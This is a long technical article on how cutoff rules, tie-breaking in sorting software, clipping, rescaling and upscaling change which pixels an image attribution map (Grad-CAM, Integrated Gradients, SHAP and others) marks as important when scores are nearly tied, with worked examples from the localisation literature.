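# Choosing Which Pixels to Show from an Attribution Map When Scores Are Nearly Tied

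## Attribution scores, ties and cutoffs

An attribution map is an array of scores, one for each pixel or region of an image, that estimates how much each one mattered to a vision model's output. The output is usually the score a classifier gives to one class, such as "dog", and most people see the map as a heatmap over the photograph. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution formally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Let $F$ be the model, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ the image and $x'$ a baseline, an input that represents the absence of evidence (for object recognition they use a black image). An attribution relative to $x'$ is then a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. Some methods don't use a baseline, but all of them return one number per pixel or region.

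Few uses of an attribution map need every pixel's score. People usually choose a cutoff, keep the pixels that score above it and treat those as the important ones. This loses little information when the scores fall into clear groups, but when thousands of scores near the cutoff are almost equal, tiny differences determine which pixels appear, and those differences may have nothing to do with the model.

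### Methods that produce attribution maps

The simplest attribution scores are gradients. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value, then keep the largest absolute value across each pixel's colour channels. A pixel gets a high attribution score if a small change in its intensity would change the class score a lot.

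Gradients fail where the model's response has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-input function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat: at an input on the flat part the gradient is zero, although that input plainly produced the 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, accumulates gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

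The scores then add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the model's output on the image and on the baseline.

SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network to the pixels, one layer at a time, using rules that keep the total constant.

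*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at a coarser scale. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each a small grid of responses from one learned filter. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. In the older networks used in the paper, the result is a 14 by 14 grid of scores, which software enlarges to the size of the image.

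Other methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. Occlusion, which goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slides a blank patch over the image and records how the output changes at each position. RISE runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives a pixel's RISE score as the expected output over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

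LIME and SHAP usually score regions of an image, often patches of similar neighbouring pixels called superpixels. LIME hides different combinations of regions, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and uses each region's coefficient as its score. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is a region's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the regions to the image. The number of orders grows factorially with the number of regions, so practical versions estimate the value from a sample.

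### Reasons for cutting a map

People most often apply a cutoff to attribution scores to display them, and even a plain heatmap can involve a kind of cutoff. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels have far higher gradients than the average, so maps could come out almost entirely black unless they capped scores at about the 99th percentile.

Cutoffs are also used to locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues took the pixels above the 95% quantile of a map as samples of the object and those below the 30% quantile as samples of the background, then gave both to a segmentation algorithm that outlined the object. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the pixels scoring above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

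A later step may also need a cut map as input. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, reduce maps to ones and zeros because the guarantee they want to apply was built for models that sort pixels into classes. Researchers often cut maps before comparing attribution methods. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested seven methods on dermatological images and reports that the choice of a single threshold can reverse their ranking.

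The cutoff is the score or rank that separates the selected set (the pixels or regions that remain) from the rest. Top-k selection keeps the k highest scores, or the top K percent, regardless of their values. Sparsification sets every score below the cutoff to zero, and binary sparsification also sets every score above it to one.

The binary form discards the sizes of the scores and the order of pixels within each group. A pixel far above the cutoff looks the same as one just above it, and two pixels with nearly equal scores end up in opposite groups if the cutoff falls between them.

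### Ties and the margin at the cutoff

Suppose a method divides an image into eight regions, A to H, and gives them the scores 0.90, 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49, 0.48, 0.20 and 0.10. The margin at the cutoff is the lowest selected score minus the highest unselected one.

| Cut | Selected set | Lowest selected | Highest unselected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | A | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Top 2 | A, B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
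| Top 3 | A, B, C | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Top 4 | A to D | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Top 5 | A to E | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Top 6 | A to F | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Top 7 | A to G | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The top-3 cut has a margin of 0.01 and the top-6 cut a margin of 0.28, so whether the map is stable depends on the cutoff. In the top 3, A is secure, but small changes in the scores could give the other two places to any of the ten possible pairs from B, C, D, E and F.

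Pixels are exactly tied when their stored scores are identical. Some exact ties are software artefacts, caused by rounding for instance, but others are correct, because inputs with the same role ought to get the same credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients gives two inputs identical scores whenever swapping them never changes the model's output and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline.

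The attribution method can also affect whether two scores tie. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline values are 0 and 0, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because that input is always the smaller one along the straight path from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values average over the orders in which the inputs can be switched from baseline to actual value, and they give each input exactly half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who supply the example, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other.

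A near-tie is a score difference that is small compared with the variation from sampling, input changes or retraining. No fixed number will do as a definition. A gap of 0.01 is large if repeated runs agree to four decimal places, and it is negligible if they differ by 0.05. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, turn this into a measurement by treating each score as a distribution over repeated runs and asking how much two distributions overlap. For bell-shaped distributions with a gap $\Delta$ between their centres and a shared standard deviation $\sigma$, their distance is

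$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distance is 0 when the distributions coincide and approaches 1 as they separate.

They count a pair as distinguishable only if the distance is at least 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. C and D, whose scores differ by 0.01, would qualify only if the standard deviation were below 0.004. F and G would qualify with a standard deviation of 0.10. If every region had a standard deviation of 0.02 and the errors were independent, D would outscore C in about 36% of runs, and G would practically never outscore F.

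### Why near-ties are normal for pixels

A full-resolution map has far more scores than a map of eight regions, so the gaps between them are usually much smaller. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 13 attribution methods with an input size of 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. If the scores run from 0 to 1, the average gap between one rank and the next is 1/50,175, or about 0.00002. If the scores are also evenly spread, a shift of 0.001 moves a pixel past about 50 others.

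Real scores bunch together, which usually makes near-ties more common. If the top 1% of pixels took up the upper half of the scale, as can happen with the outliers that Smilkov and colleagues describe, the other 49,674 would share the lower half, with an average gap of about 0.00001. Some methods also produce maps with very little contrast. Nishankar and colleagues used an index of concentration that is 0 for a uniform map and nears 1 when a few pixels hold almost all of the attribution. RISE maps scored between 0.022 and 0.036 on all eight of their models.

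Coarse maps only partly avoid near-ties. A 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid has 196 scores, with an average gap of about 0.005 between consecutive scores. But enlarging the grid to the full image size adds intermediate values that form gradual transitions, and a cutoff within one of these transitions separates pixels with nearly equal scores.

In a controlled setting, Conti and colleagues kept the true importance of the features between 0 and 0.4 while adding more features. As the range became more crowded, the number of top ranks that stayed distinguishable fell steadily. They used tables rather than images, but adding more scores to a fixed range crowds them in the same way.

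### Three sources of variation

Scores can change places for three quite separate reasons.

Random sampling inside the method is the easiest source of variation to see. SmoothGrad, RISE, LIME and sampled versions of SHAP all draw random numbers, so two runs on the same image and model give somewhat different scores. A pixel's selection frequency, the share of repeated runs in which it is selected, measures this effect. In a top-3 cut, it is near 100% for region A and well below that for C. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM draw no random numbers, so they do not vary in this way. Fixing the random seed, as Nishankar and colleagues did, makes a run repeatable, but the choice among near-tied pixels remains just as accidental. Drawing more samples reduces the variation. In experiments by Conti and colleagues, SHAP scores were practically identical across 50 runs on two of four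 datasets because the samples were large.

Small changes to the input can reorder scores even when the method is deterministic. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the gradient at a single pixel along a short line between two images that look the same to a human. The model classified every image on the line correctly, yet the gradient changed sharply, by amounts that were sizeable compared with the largest gradient in the image. Later work found the same fragility in many attribution methods. Researchers therefore look for certified pixels, which are guaranteed, at a stated confidence, to stay inside or outside the selected set for all input changes up to a stated size.

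The usual measure of such a change is top-k intersection, the share of the k selected pixels that two maps have in common. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, write it as $|S \cap T| / k$, where $S$ and $T$ are the two selected sets. If a little noise lifts D above C, the top-3 intersection drops to 2/3 while the top-6 intersection stays at 1. The measure does not depend on how close the scores were, so the top-3 intersection would also be 2/3 if H, with its score of 0.10, had replaced C.

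Retraining a model from different random weights produces different final weights, which sometimes compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the attribution scores should then be identical too. Gradients and Integrated Gradients meet this requirement but LRP does not, so LRP can reorder pixels even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. More often, the retrained model computes a slightly different function, and then any method may reorder pixels. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes pixel-level maps as sensitive to noise and model stochasticity, and therefore ranks blocks of pixels instead.

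Removing one source of instability does not remove the others. With enough masks, RISE could rank C above D in every run, but an invisible change to the photograph or retraining the network could still reverse their order. Which source matters depends on the claim. Someone describing what one model did with one image needs to control the sampling. If they present the selected pixels as evidence that would hold for any near-identical photograph, they also need to test input changes. A claim about networks trained in a certain way requires testing several of them.

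### Stability and faithfulness

A selection can pass all of these tests and still misrepresent the model. The tests check whether the selected set stays the same when something irrelevant changes (stability), not whether the scores match what drives the model's output (faithfulness).

*Feature salience* (2026) includes an edge-detection filter as a baseline alongside real attribution methods. The filter scores pixels from the image alone, so its map is identical across repeated runs and doesn't change when the model is retrained, even though it contains no information about the model. Conti and colleagues likewise note that their own measure gives the highest possible stability to a method whose scores settle on arbitrary but distinct constants.

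Something similar happens with methods in use. Attention Rollout traces how a transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, mixes information between patches from layer to layer. Nishankar and colleagues could apply it to only one model, where its sensitivity to small input changes was 0.090, the lowest of 13 methods, versus 2.692 for plain gradients. But its maps were nearly flat, and its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, compared with about 61% for a random pixel.

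That last comparison needs care because a faithful map need not stay on the object. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly where Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf, which the model may well have used. They turned to formal requirements partly because they could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or side effects of altering the image. Removal tests are directly affected by these side effects, since they hide chosen pixels and measure how the output changes. The standard faithfulness scores don't resolve much either. Nishankar and colleagues found that one of them, which correlates attribution scores with output changes, averaged between −0.072 and 0.085 and did not distinguish the methods. They limit this finding to their settings, which used 20 test runs per image instead of the default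 100.

Conti and colleagues point out that even a faithful and unbiased method can look unstable when the true importances are close together. If B to F matter almost equally to the model, the second and third members of a faithful top-3 list will keep changing. Fixing the seed so that the list is always A, B, C would be more misleading.

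## Preparing the scores and handling exact ties

Before anyone chooses a cutoff, software usually merges the colour channels, rescales and clips the scores, and enlarges the map to the size of the photograph. It often also saves the map in a format with fewer distinct values. Any of these steps can change which pixels a cutoff selects by reordering the scores or making unequal scores identical.

### Colour channels and signs

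A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and gradient-based methods return a score for each. In Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017), for example, the attribution for a photograph of a fireboat is an array with height, width and a third dimension for colour. To rank pixels, someone has to turn the three scores into one, and the common ways of doing so can disagree completely:

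| Pixel | Channel scores | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.4, −0.4, 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Q | +0.3, +0.2, +0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| R | +0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Q ranks first by the sum, P by the sum of absolute values, and R by the largest absolute value. One argument for using the plain sum with Integrated Gradients is that the pixel scores still add up to the change in the model's output. But the sum gives P the same score as a pixel that had no effect in any channel.

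Researchers treat the three color channels differently. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value across the channels, while Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, summed the channels. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, count every channel separately, so a 224 by 224 image has 150,528 scores. The top 20% is then about 30,100 scores, which could belong to between about 10,000 and 30,100 pixels.

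Signs raise a similar problem. A positive score counts towards the class and a negative one against it. If region C in the running example scored −0.51 instead of 0.51, it would still be third by magnitude, but a signed ranking would put it last, below H. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) warn that ignoring the sign can make maps from two very different networks look alike.

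They noticed that negative scores arise in two ways. Some lie beside positive scores in the same feature, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of an edge. Occasionally a whole feature has negative scores, which makes it evidence against the class. They recommend showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative scores only if those prove mostly redundant. Setting negative scores to zero, as Grad-CAM does, also creates an exact tie among all those pixels.

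For methods that average many maps, the ranking also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. Levine and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad averages signed gradients and that users typically take absolute values afterwards, whereas the variant Levine and colleagues propose takes them first. Suppose one pixel's gradient is +0.4 in half of the noisy copies and −0.4 in the other half, while a second pixel's gradient is always +0.2. Averaging first gives scores of 0 and 0.2, so the second pixel ranks higher, but taking absolute values first gives 0.4 and 0.2, which reverses the order.

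### Rescaling and clipping

The simplest way to display a map is to scale its scores linearly so that the largest magnitude has a brightness of 255, the maximum in an 8-bit image. This keeps the order of the scores, so a top-k selection stays the same. Levine and colleagues argue that ranks matter more than magnitudes because people nearly always normalise a map before showing it.

A fixed cutoff is more sensitive to rescaling. In the running example, a rule that keeps scores of at least 0.5 selects A to D. If we first divide all the scores by the maximum, 0.90, E becomes 0.54 and F becomes 0.53, so the same rule selects A to F. If we instead rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, E becomes 0.49 and the rule selects A to D again.

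Rescaling can also change the order when it treats parts of the data differently. Sundararajan and colleagues scale positive and negative scores separately and show them in green and red. If the largest positive score is 0.9 and the most negative is −0.3, both get full brightness (255). A pixel at −0.2 then gets brightness 170 and looks stronger than a pixel at +0.5, which gets 142. Levine and colleagues rescale each noisy copy's map before averaging, which can also reorder pixels because it gives more weight to copies with small gradients.

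Clipping replaces every score above a limit with the limit itself, which keeps a few outliers from turning the rest of the map black. In the fireboat photograph, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the top 500 pixels held only 7.7% of the total attribution, but a plain linear display showed little besides those pixels. To cover 75% of the positive attribution, they had to include pixels that scored about 1/25 of the maximum. These pixels had a brightness of about 10, which looked black. Clipping at the 99th percentile lowered the maximum to about 5 times their score, which raised their brightness to about 50 and made them visible.

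Clipping the highest scores creates a large exact tie at the top. In a 224 by 224 map, clipping at the 99th percentile leaves about 500 of the 50,176 pixels at the maximum. A top-1000 cut still includes them all, but a top-100 cut has to pick 100 of the 500 even though their scores are identical. Kim and colleagues capped their maps at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles, which would tie about 250 pixels at each end of a map this size. An easy way to avoid the problem is to rank the original scores and clip only the copy for display.

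Clipping doesn't always help the viewer either. Sundararajan and colleagues had five ophthalmologists compare plain and clipped maps for 87 retinal photographs, with two doctors judging each photograph. The clipped maps capped scores at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero. The doctors preferred the plain maps by about 2 to 1. The clipped maps missed important features less often but highlighted irrelevant ones more often. The researchers concluded that they had probably clipped too aggressively and suggested giving viewers a slider.

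The experiment measured which map the doctors preferred, not whether it improved their diagnoses. Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on the viewer. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the photograph that is not a sign of disease. The researchers suspect that some makes of camera were used disproportionately for certain types of case, and that the model learned to use the notch as a clue. A doctor might find the highlighted notch distracting, but a developer would want to know about it.

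In a second comparison, on 51 photographs, the doctors preferred outlines to the clipped maps, again by about 2 to 1, although the outlines missed features more often. To make the outlines, the researchers filled small holes in the highlighted areas, removed small stray patches and traced the borders of what remained. These steps, applied after the cut, can add low-scoring pixels inside a hole to the selected set and remove isolated high-scoring pixels from it.

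### Ties at zero

Exact ties are also common at the bottom of the scale. Kim and colleagues' attribution method, RectGrad, discards weak signals in every layer of the network using a percentile cutoff. Raising the cutoff from the 20th to the 80th percentile did not significantly change their maps. They suspect that most of the importance scores inside the network were exactly zero, because its units output zero whenever their input is negative. The cutoffs at all those percentiles would then have been about zero.

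The same thing can happen to the final map. Suppose a user asks for the top 50% of pixels, but 60% of pixels score exactly 0 and the rest score higher. The median is then 0, so a rule that keeps every pixel at or above the median keeps the entire image, while a rule that keeps only pixels strictly above the median keeps 40% of it.

### Enlarging and storing the map

A 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map has 49 scores, and enlarging it to 224 by 224 without interpolation copies each score to a 32 by 32 block of 1,024 pixels. The top 1,000 pixels then all come from the highest-scoring block (assuming no other block ties with it), which leaves out 24 pixels with the same score. The top 5,000 pixels include four complete blocks and 904 pixels of a fifth.

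Interpolation, which blends neighbouring scores, removes most of these ties without adding information about the model. If two adjacent blocks score 0.52 and 0.51, linear interpolation fills the 32 steps between their centres with values about 0.0003 apart. A cutoff within that range produces a smooth border whose position depends on the interpolation formula. Areas where all the neighbouring scores are zero stay tied at zero. It is safer to choose among the 49 original scores and then scale the selection up to the size of the image.

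Saving a map as an ordinary greyscale image rounds every score to one of 256 levels. A map of 50,176 pixels then has an average of 196 pixels per level. If the maximum of 0.90 becomes 255, each level covers a range of about 0.0035, so scores of 0.511 and 0.512 both become 145. Scores 0.01 apart, as in the running example, would stay distinct, but most of the much closer scores in a full-resolution map would become tied.

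The average also understates the problem, because real scores bunch together at the low end. In the fireboat example, before clipping, the pixels outside the group that held 75% of the attribution all had a brightness of about 10 or less, so they shared about 11 of the 256 levels. Low-precision arithmetic can also create ties, even if the scores are never saved as an image. The 16-bit floating-point format often used to speed up neural networks has only 1,024 distinct values from 0.5 up to 1.

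### How software orders equal scores

When scores tie exactly, the sorting software decides which pixels come first. This affects the selected set only when more pixels tie at the cutoff than there are places left. NVIDIA's *Top-K*, the documentation for a set of GPU selection functions, illustrates this with an example that selects the top three from 10, 8, 8, 8, 6 and 5. The 10 is always selected, but two runs on the same data can return different pairs of 8s.

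NVIDIA plans to make selection repeatable by default, with ties going to the item that comes first in the array. As of June 2026, however, the functions worked only in the mode that doesn't guarantee the same selection each time.

The two Python libraries that people most often use for this task don't guarantee an order by default either:

- NumPy normally sorts with an algorithm that may rearrange equal values. Users can request a stable sort, which keeps equal values in their original array order. Its faster partial sort, NumPy's `argpartition`, makes no promise about which of several equal values it selects.
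- PyTorch's *torch.sort* also has a stable option that is off by default. In the documentation's example, an array alternates between 0 and 1, and the default sort returns the positions of the zeros in a scrambled order beginning 2, 16, 4. The stable sort returns them as 0, 2, 4 and so on.
- PyTorch's *torch.topk* has no stable option. As of version 2.13, the documentation warns that the positions returned for tied values may vary from one call to the next. Its "sorted" setting only controls the order of the output.

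Changing the hardware or software version can change which tied pixels are selected. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Function torch.max() return indices inconsistency between cup and gpu* explains that CPUs and GPUs may break ties differently, and that forcing them to agree would make the GPU much slower. While building a text-search index, Bakshi (2025) found that PyTorch 2.0.1 and 2.1.0 returned sorted positions in different orders (*PyTorch .sort Behavior Changes from Version 2.0.1 to 2.1.0*). This didn't affect the final index, but it might change a top-k selection.

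A stable sort makes the result repeatable, but it can leave a spatial pattern. Arrays usually store an image row by row from the top, so a rule that takes the earliest tied pixels favours the top of the image. MindSpore, another machine-learning library, documents this rule for its top-k function. If the 500 pixels tied after clipping lie partly on a dog's head and partly on its paws, a top-100 cut might show only the head.

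Ties at zero can produce a larger pattern. If 60% of pixels score 0 and are spread evenly over the image, a top-50% cut includes every pixel with a positive score and about 5,000 of the zeros. Taking the earliest zeros fills roughly the top 37 rows, and a viewer could easily mistake this band for something the model had responded to.

Many programmers find the highest scores by sorting in ascending order and reading the list backwards. This also reverses the order of tied pixels, so even a stable sort favours the bottom of the image rather than the top. NumPy 2.5.0 added a descending option, which avoids the reversal when combined with the stable option. If the colour channels are still separate and the array stores all the red values first, taking the earliest tied values favours red over green and blue.

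### Resolving a tie at the cutoff

The first check is whether the tie existed before clipping, enlarging or rounding. If it didn't, going back to the earlier scores removes it. If the attribution method itself gave the pixels equal scores, someone has to choose a rule for handling the tie. Suppose the only surviving copy of the running example has scores rounded to one decimal place: A has 0.9, B to F all have 0.5, G has 0.2 and H has 0.1. A top-3 cut includes A, which leaves five pixels tied for the other two places.

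| Rule | Selected set | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all tied regions | A to F | 6 |
| Drop all tied regions | A | 1 |
| Take the earliest in the array | A, B, C | 3 |
| Choose at random | A and two of B to F | 3 |

Array order gives the same answer here as the unrounded scores, but only because the list already runs from highest to lowest.

Keeping all the tied regions treats equal scores equally. Levine and colleagues do this implicitly by setting every score at or above the cutoff to one. It works well when the tied group is small. For example, the top-1000 cut of the enlarged Grad-CAM map would grow to only 1,024 pixels. But a top-100 cut of the clipped map would grow to about 500 pixels, and a cutoff at zero could select the whole image.

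Dropping all the tied regions also treats them equally, and it suits someone who wants to show only regions that clearly outscore the rest. But it can leave few or no regions to show. For example, the top-100 cut of the clipped map would be empty because all of its candidates tie at the maximum.

Random choice is useful when the selected set must have a fixed size, such as when comparing two maps by their top-k intersection. In the example, each of the five tied regions has a 40% chance of selection. Recording the random seed and software version lets others reproduce the choice, and repeating the analysis with several seeds shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice. The random numbers should only order pixels with equal scores. Some people instead add a little noise to every score, which can also reorder near-tied pixels whose scores differ.

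## Choosing a cutoff rule

Once the scores are in their final order, the remaining decision is how far down the list to go. Let $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \ldots \ge s_{(n)}$ be the scores from highest to lowest. Every rule in this section keeps the first $k$ of them, and the rules differ only in how they set $k$. On regions A to H, eight rules produce five different selected sets:

| Rule | Setting | Selected set | Margin | Cuts inside B to F? |
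|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 0.5 | A to D | 0.01 | Yes |
| Fraction of the maximum | 20% | A to G | 0.10 | No |
| Top-k | k = 3 | A to C | 0.01 | Yes |
| Share of the total | 80% | A to F | 0.28 | No |
| Largest gap | none | A | 0.38 | No |
| Otsu | none | A to F | 0.28 | No |
| Kapur | bins 0.01 wide | A to D | 0.01 | Yes |
| Kapur | bins 0.1 wide | A to F | 0.28 | No |
| Longest unchanged mask | none | A | 0.38 | No |

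B to F are nearly tied. None of the rules takes near-ties into account, and changing the setting of any of the first four can move its cutoff into or out of this group. For example, a fixed cutoff of 0.45 keeps A to F, and a 75% share of the total keeps A to E.

### Fixed values and fractions of the maximum

A fixed cutoff $t$ keeps every region with $s_i \ge t$. It makes sense when the scores have units that mean the same thing in every image. If an occlusion score is the drop in the model's probability for "dog", a cutoff of 0.1 keeps the regions whose removal lowers that probability by at least ten percentage points, and some images may have no such region. Most attribution scores have no such units, and their range varies greatly from image to image. Software that keeps only scores strictly above $t$ also drops regions that score exactly $t$. With a cutoff of 0.5, it selects A to C but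 not D, which scores exactly 0.50.

The usual remedy for varying ranges is to set the cutoff at a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest score:

$$S = \{\, i : s_i \ge \alpha \max_j s_j \,\}$$

Doubling every score no longer changes the selected set. With $\alpha$ = 20%, the cutoff for A to H is 0.18, which keeps G even though it scores less than half as much as F. The cutoff falls inside the near-tied group only when $\alpha$ is between about 53% and 58%.

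This rule's weakness is that the highest-scoring region sets the cutoff for all the others. If A scored 1.01 instead of 0.90, the cutoff would rise to 0.202 and G would drop out, although G's score had not changed. The result also depends on how the software rescales the map. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes two conventions. One divides the scores by the maximum, and the other first shifts them so that the minimum becomes zero, then divides by the new maximum. With the second, G's score becomes 0.125, so a 20% cutoff selects A to F.

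### Where the 15% and 20% rules come from

Both percentages come from weakly supervised object localisation. In this task, researchers train a model only on image labels such as "duck" and then use its attribution maps to find the object.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced the 20% rule in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), along with class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights the last feature maps by the classifier's weights. To turn a map into a box, they kept the pixels above 20% of the maximum and drew the tightest box around the largest connected group.

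For their best test result, they drew two boxes, one tight and one loose, for each of the two most likely classes and one loose box for the third. They chose this scheme because it had helped on the validation images. It cut the error rate to 37.1%, from 42.9% with one box for each of the five most likely classes.

The 15% rule comes from the Grad-CAM paper by Selvaraju and colleagues, who otherwise drew boxes in the same way. They reported that Grad-CAM gave the wrong class or location in 56.51% of images, against 57.20% for CAM. The CAM figure matches the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with a 20% cutoff, so the two results differ in cutoff as well as attribution method. Classification also affects the comparison, because the network used for CAM misclassified about 3 percentage points more images. The 0.69-point gap is therefore weak evidence about which map is better.

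A comparison can be unfair even when both methods use the same cutoff. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) applied the same cutoff to their own method and Grad-CAM. Their method's advantage grew as they raised the cutoff, which they attribute to the generally lower intensity of Grad-CAM's maps. The size of the improvement therefore depended partly on the cutoff.

### How fixed cutoffs distorted localisation results

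Choe and colleagues tested how much five later methods improved on CAM when each method used its own best cutoff. They ran the comparison on three networks and three datasets. For every combination, they tried 30 random settings and chose among them using the same small set of labelled images. They measured box quality by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area the two cover. On two datasets, a method's score was the share of images with an IoU of at least 0.5, at the single cutoff that maximised that share. On the third, which had pixel-level outlines of the objects, they averaged precision over all cutoffs.

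Earlier papers had reported large gains over CAM, such as a rise in localisation accuracy from 49.4% to 62.3% on a dataset of bird photographs. In the new test, CAM averaged 63.8% across all networks and datasets, and the best later method scored 0.2 points higher. Predicting a blob in the centre of every image, without using a model, scored 52.3%.

This is partly because several later methods spread high scores over more of the object. At a fixed cutoff, this produces a larger box, which often fits better. CAM can produce a similar box with a different cutoff. However, the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the earlier papers also used different training settings and amounts of labelled data for tuning.

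Fixed cutoffs were common, and *MinMaxCAM* (2021) lists six papers that used a preset value of 0.2. Finding the best cutoff instead requires the true bounding boxes. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022) argues that choosing it on the test images violates the task's premise that no boxes are needed. The resulting score measures how well a map could do with ideal tuning, which someone without labels may never achieve.

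It can also make localisation look more accurate than it is, because any box with an IoU above 0.5 counts as a full success. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) cites a result that scored 98.45% on the bird dataset by this measure but had an IoU of only 73.12%.

For some images, no cutoff separates the object from the background. Choe and colleagues prove that, even with perfect knowledge of how strongly each patch indicates the class, a cutoff recovers the object only if no background patch outscores any part of the object. Their example is a duck on water. Water appears in duck photographs more often than a duck's feet do, so any cutoff low enough to include the feet also includes the water. *CREAM* (2022) describes a milder version in CAM maps, where the scores of an object's less distinctive parts are indistinguishable from those of the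 background. These near-ties cause the bounding box to miss part of the object.

### Fractions of the maximum in recent work

Researchers still use fractions of the maximum score as cutoffs, but they have not settled on one fraction. *Semantic-Aware Graph Matching Mechanism for Multi-Label Image Recognition* (2023) keeps the 20% rule and describes the figure as "empirically set". *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024) sets all Grad-CAM scores below 30% of the maximum to zero and reports more coherent maps. The change also removes negative values at an earlier step, so the improvement may not come from the cutoff.

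*Region-CAM* (2025) used a 35% cutoff. Its results varied with the cutoff, but its maps beat those of three other methods at every cutoff tested, which is better evidence than beating them at only one.

*A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), which deals with radar images, gives the highest figure, 45%. In its example, a 30% cutoff produced a box with too much background, while a cutoff above 45% excluded part of the object. The best of three cutoffs varied between images, and the paper suggests adjusting the cutoff for each image in future work.

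In the running example, A to H, cutoffs of 30%, 35% and 45% all select A to F, while 15% and 20% also include G. Because the gap between the scores of F and G is wide, changing the cutoff affects the selection less here than it would on a full-resolution map.

### Top-k and percentile cuts

Top-k selection is the only one of these rules that gives the same result after any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. But it returns $k$ regions regardless of how many matter, and it cuts off after the $k$th region even if the next one scores nearly the same.

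In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) built 64-by-64-pixel images containing a letter and up to two boxes, and trained models to rely on known combinations of these objects. This let them compare each attribution map with the objects the model used. For one measure, they set $k$ to the number of pixels in the relevant object, kept the $k$ top-scoring pixels, and calculated their IoU with that object. They warn that the IoU can vary significantly with $k$, and illustrate this with an Integrated Gradients map.

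The effect arises even with a perfect map. In one of their examples, the object has 247 pixels, about 6% of the image. If all 247 rank first, the IoU is 1 at $k$ = 247, but it falls to about 0.60 for the top 10% of pixels and 0.30 for the top 20%. Setting $k$ to the object's size avoids this penalty, but outside a simulation nobody knows how many pixels the model relies on.

Even the right $k$ for one object can hide another. In the same example, pixels score 1 in the first object, 0.8 in a second object and 0.001 in the background. A top-247 cut keeps the first object but none of the second, even though the second holds 24% of the total attribution. Cutting at half the maximum score would keep both.

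Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar evaluated attribution maps both by IoU, which requires a cutoff, and by adding up the uncut scores inside each object. The summed scores shifted from relevant to irrelevant objects as more objects appeared in the image, an effect that was barely visible in the IoU. Their main finding, that attribution methods performed worse when a model relied on several objects together, held under both measures.

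### Searching for the best percentage

In *MetaCAM*, Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023) looked for a good percentage by experiment. Their method adds up maps from several attribution methods, keeps the top k% of the summed scores and sets the rest to zero. For each combination of image, class and model, they tested 64 sets of maps and a range of percentages, typically 15% to 45%. They scored the results with ROAD, a removal test.

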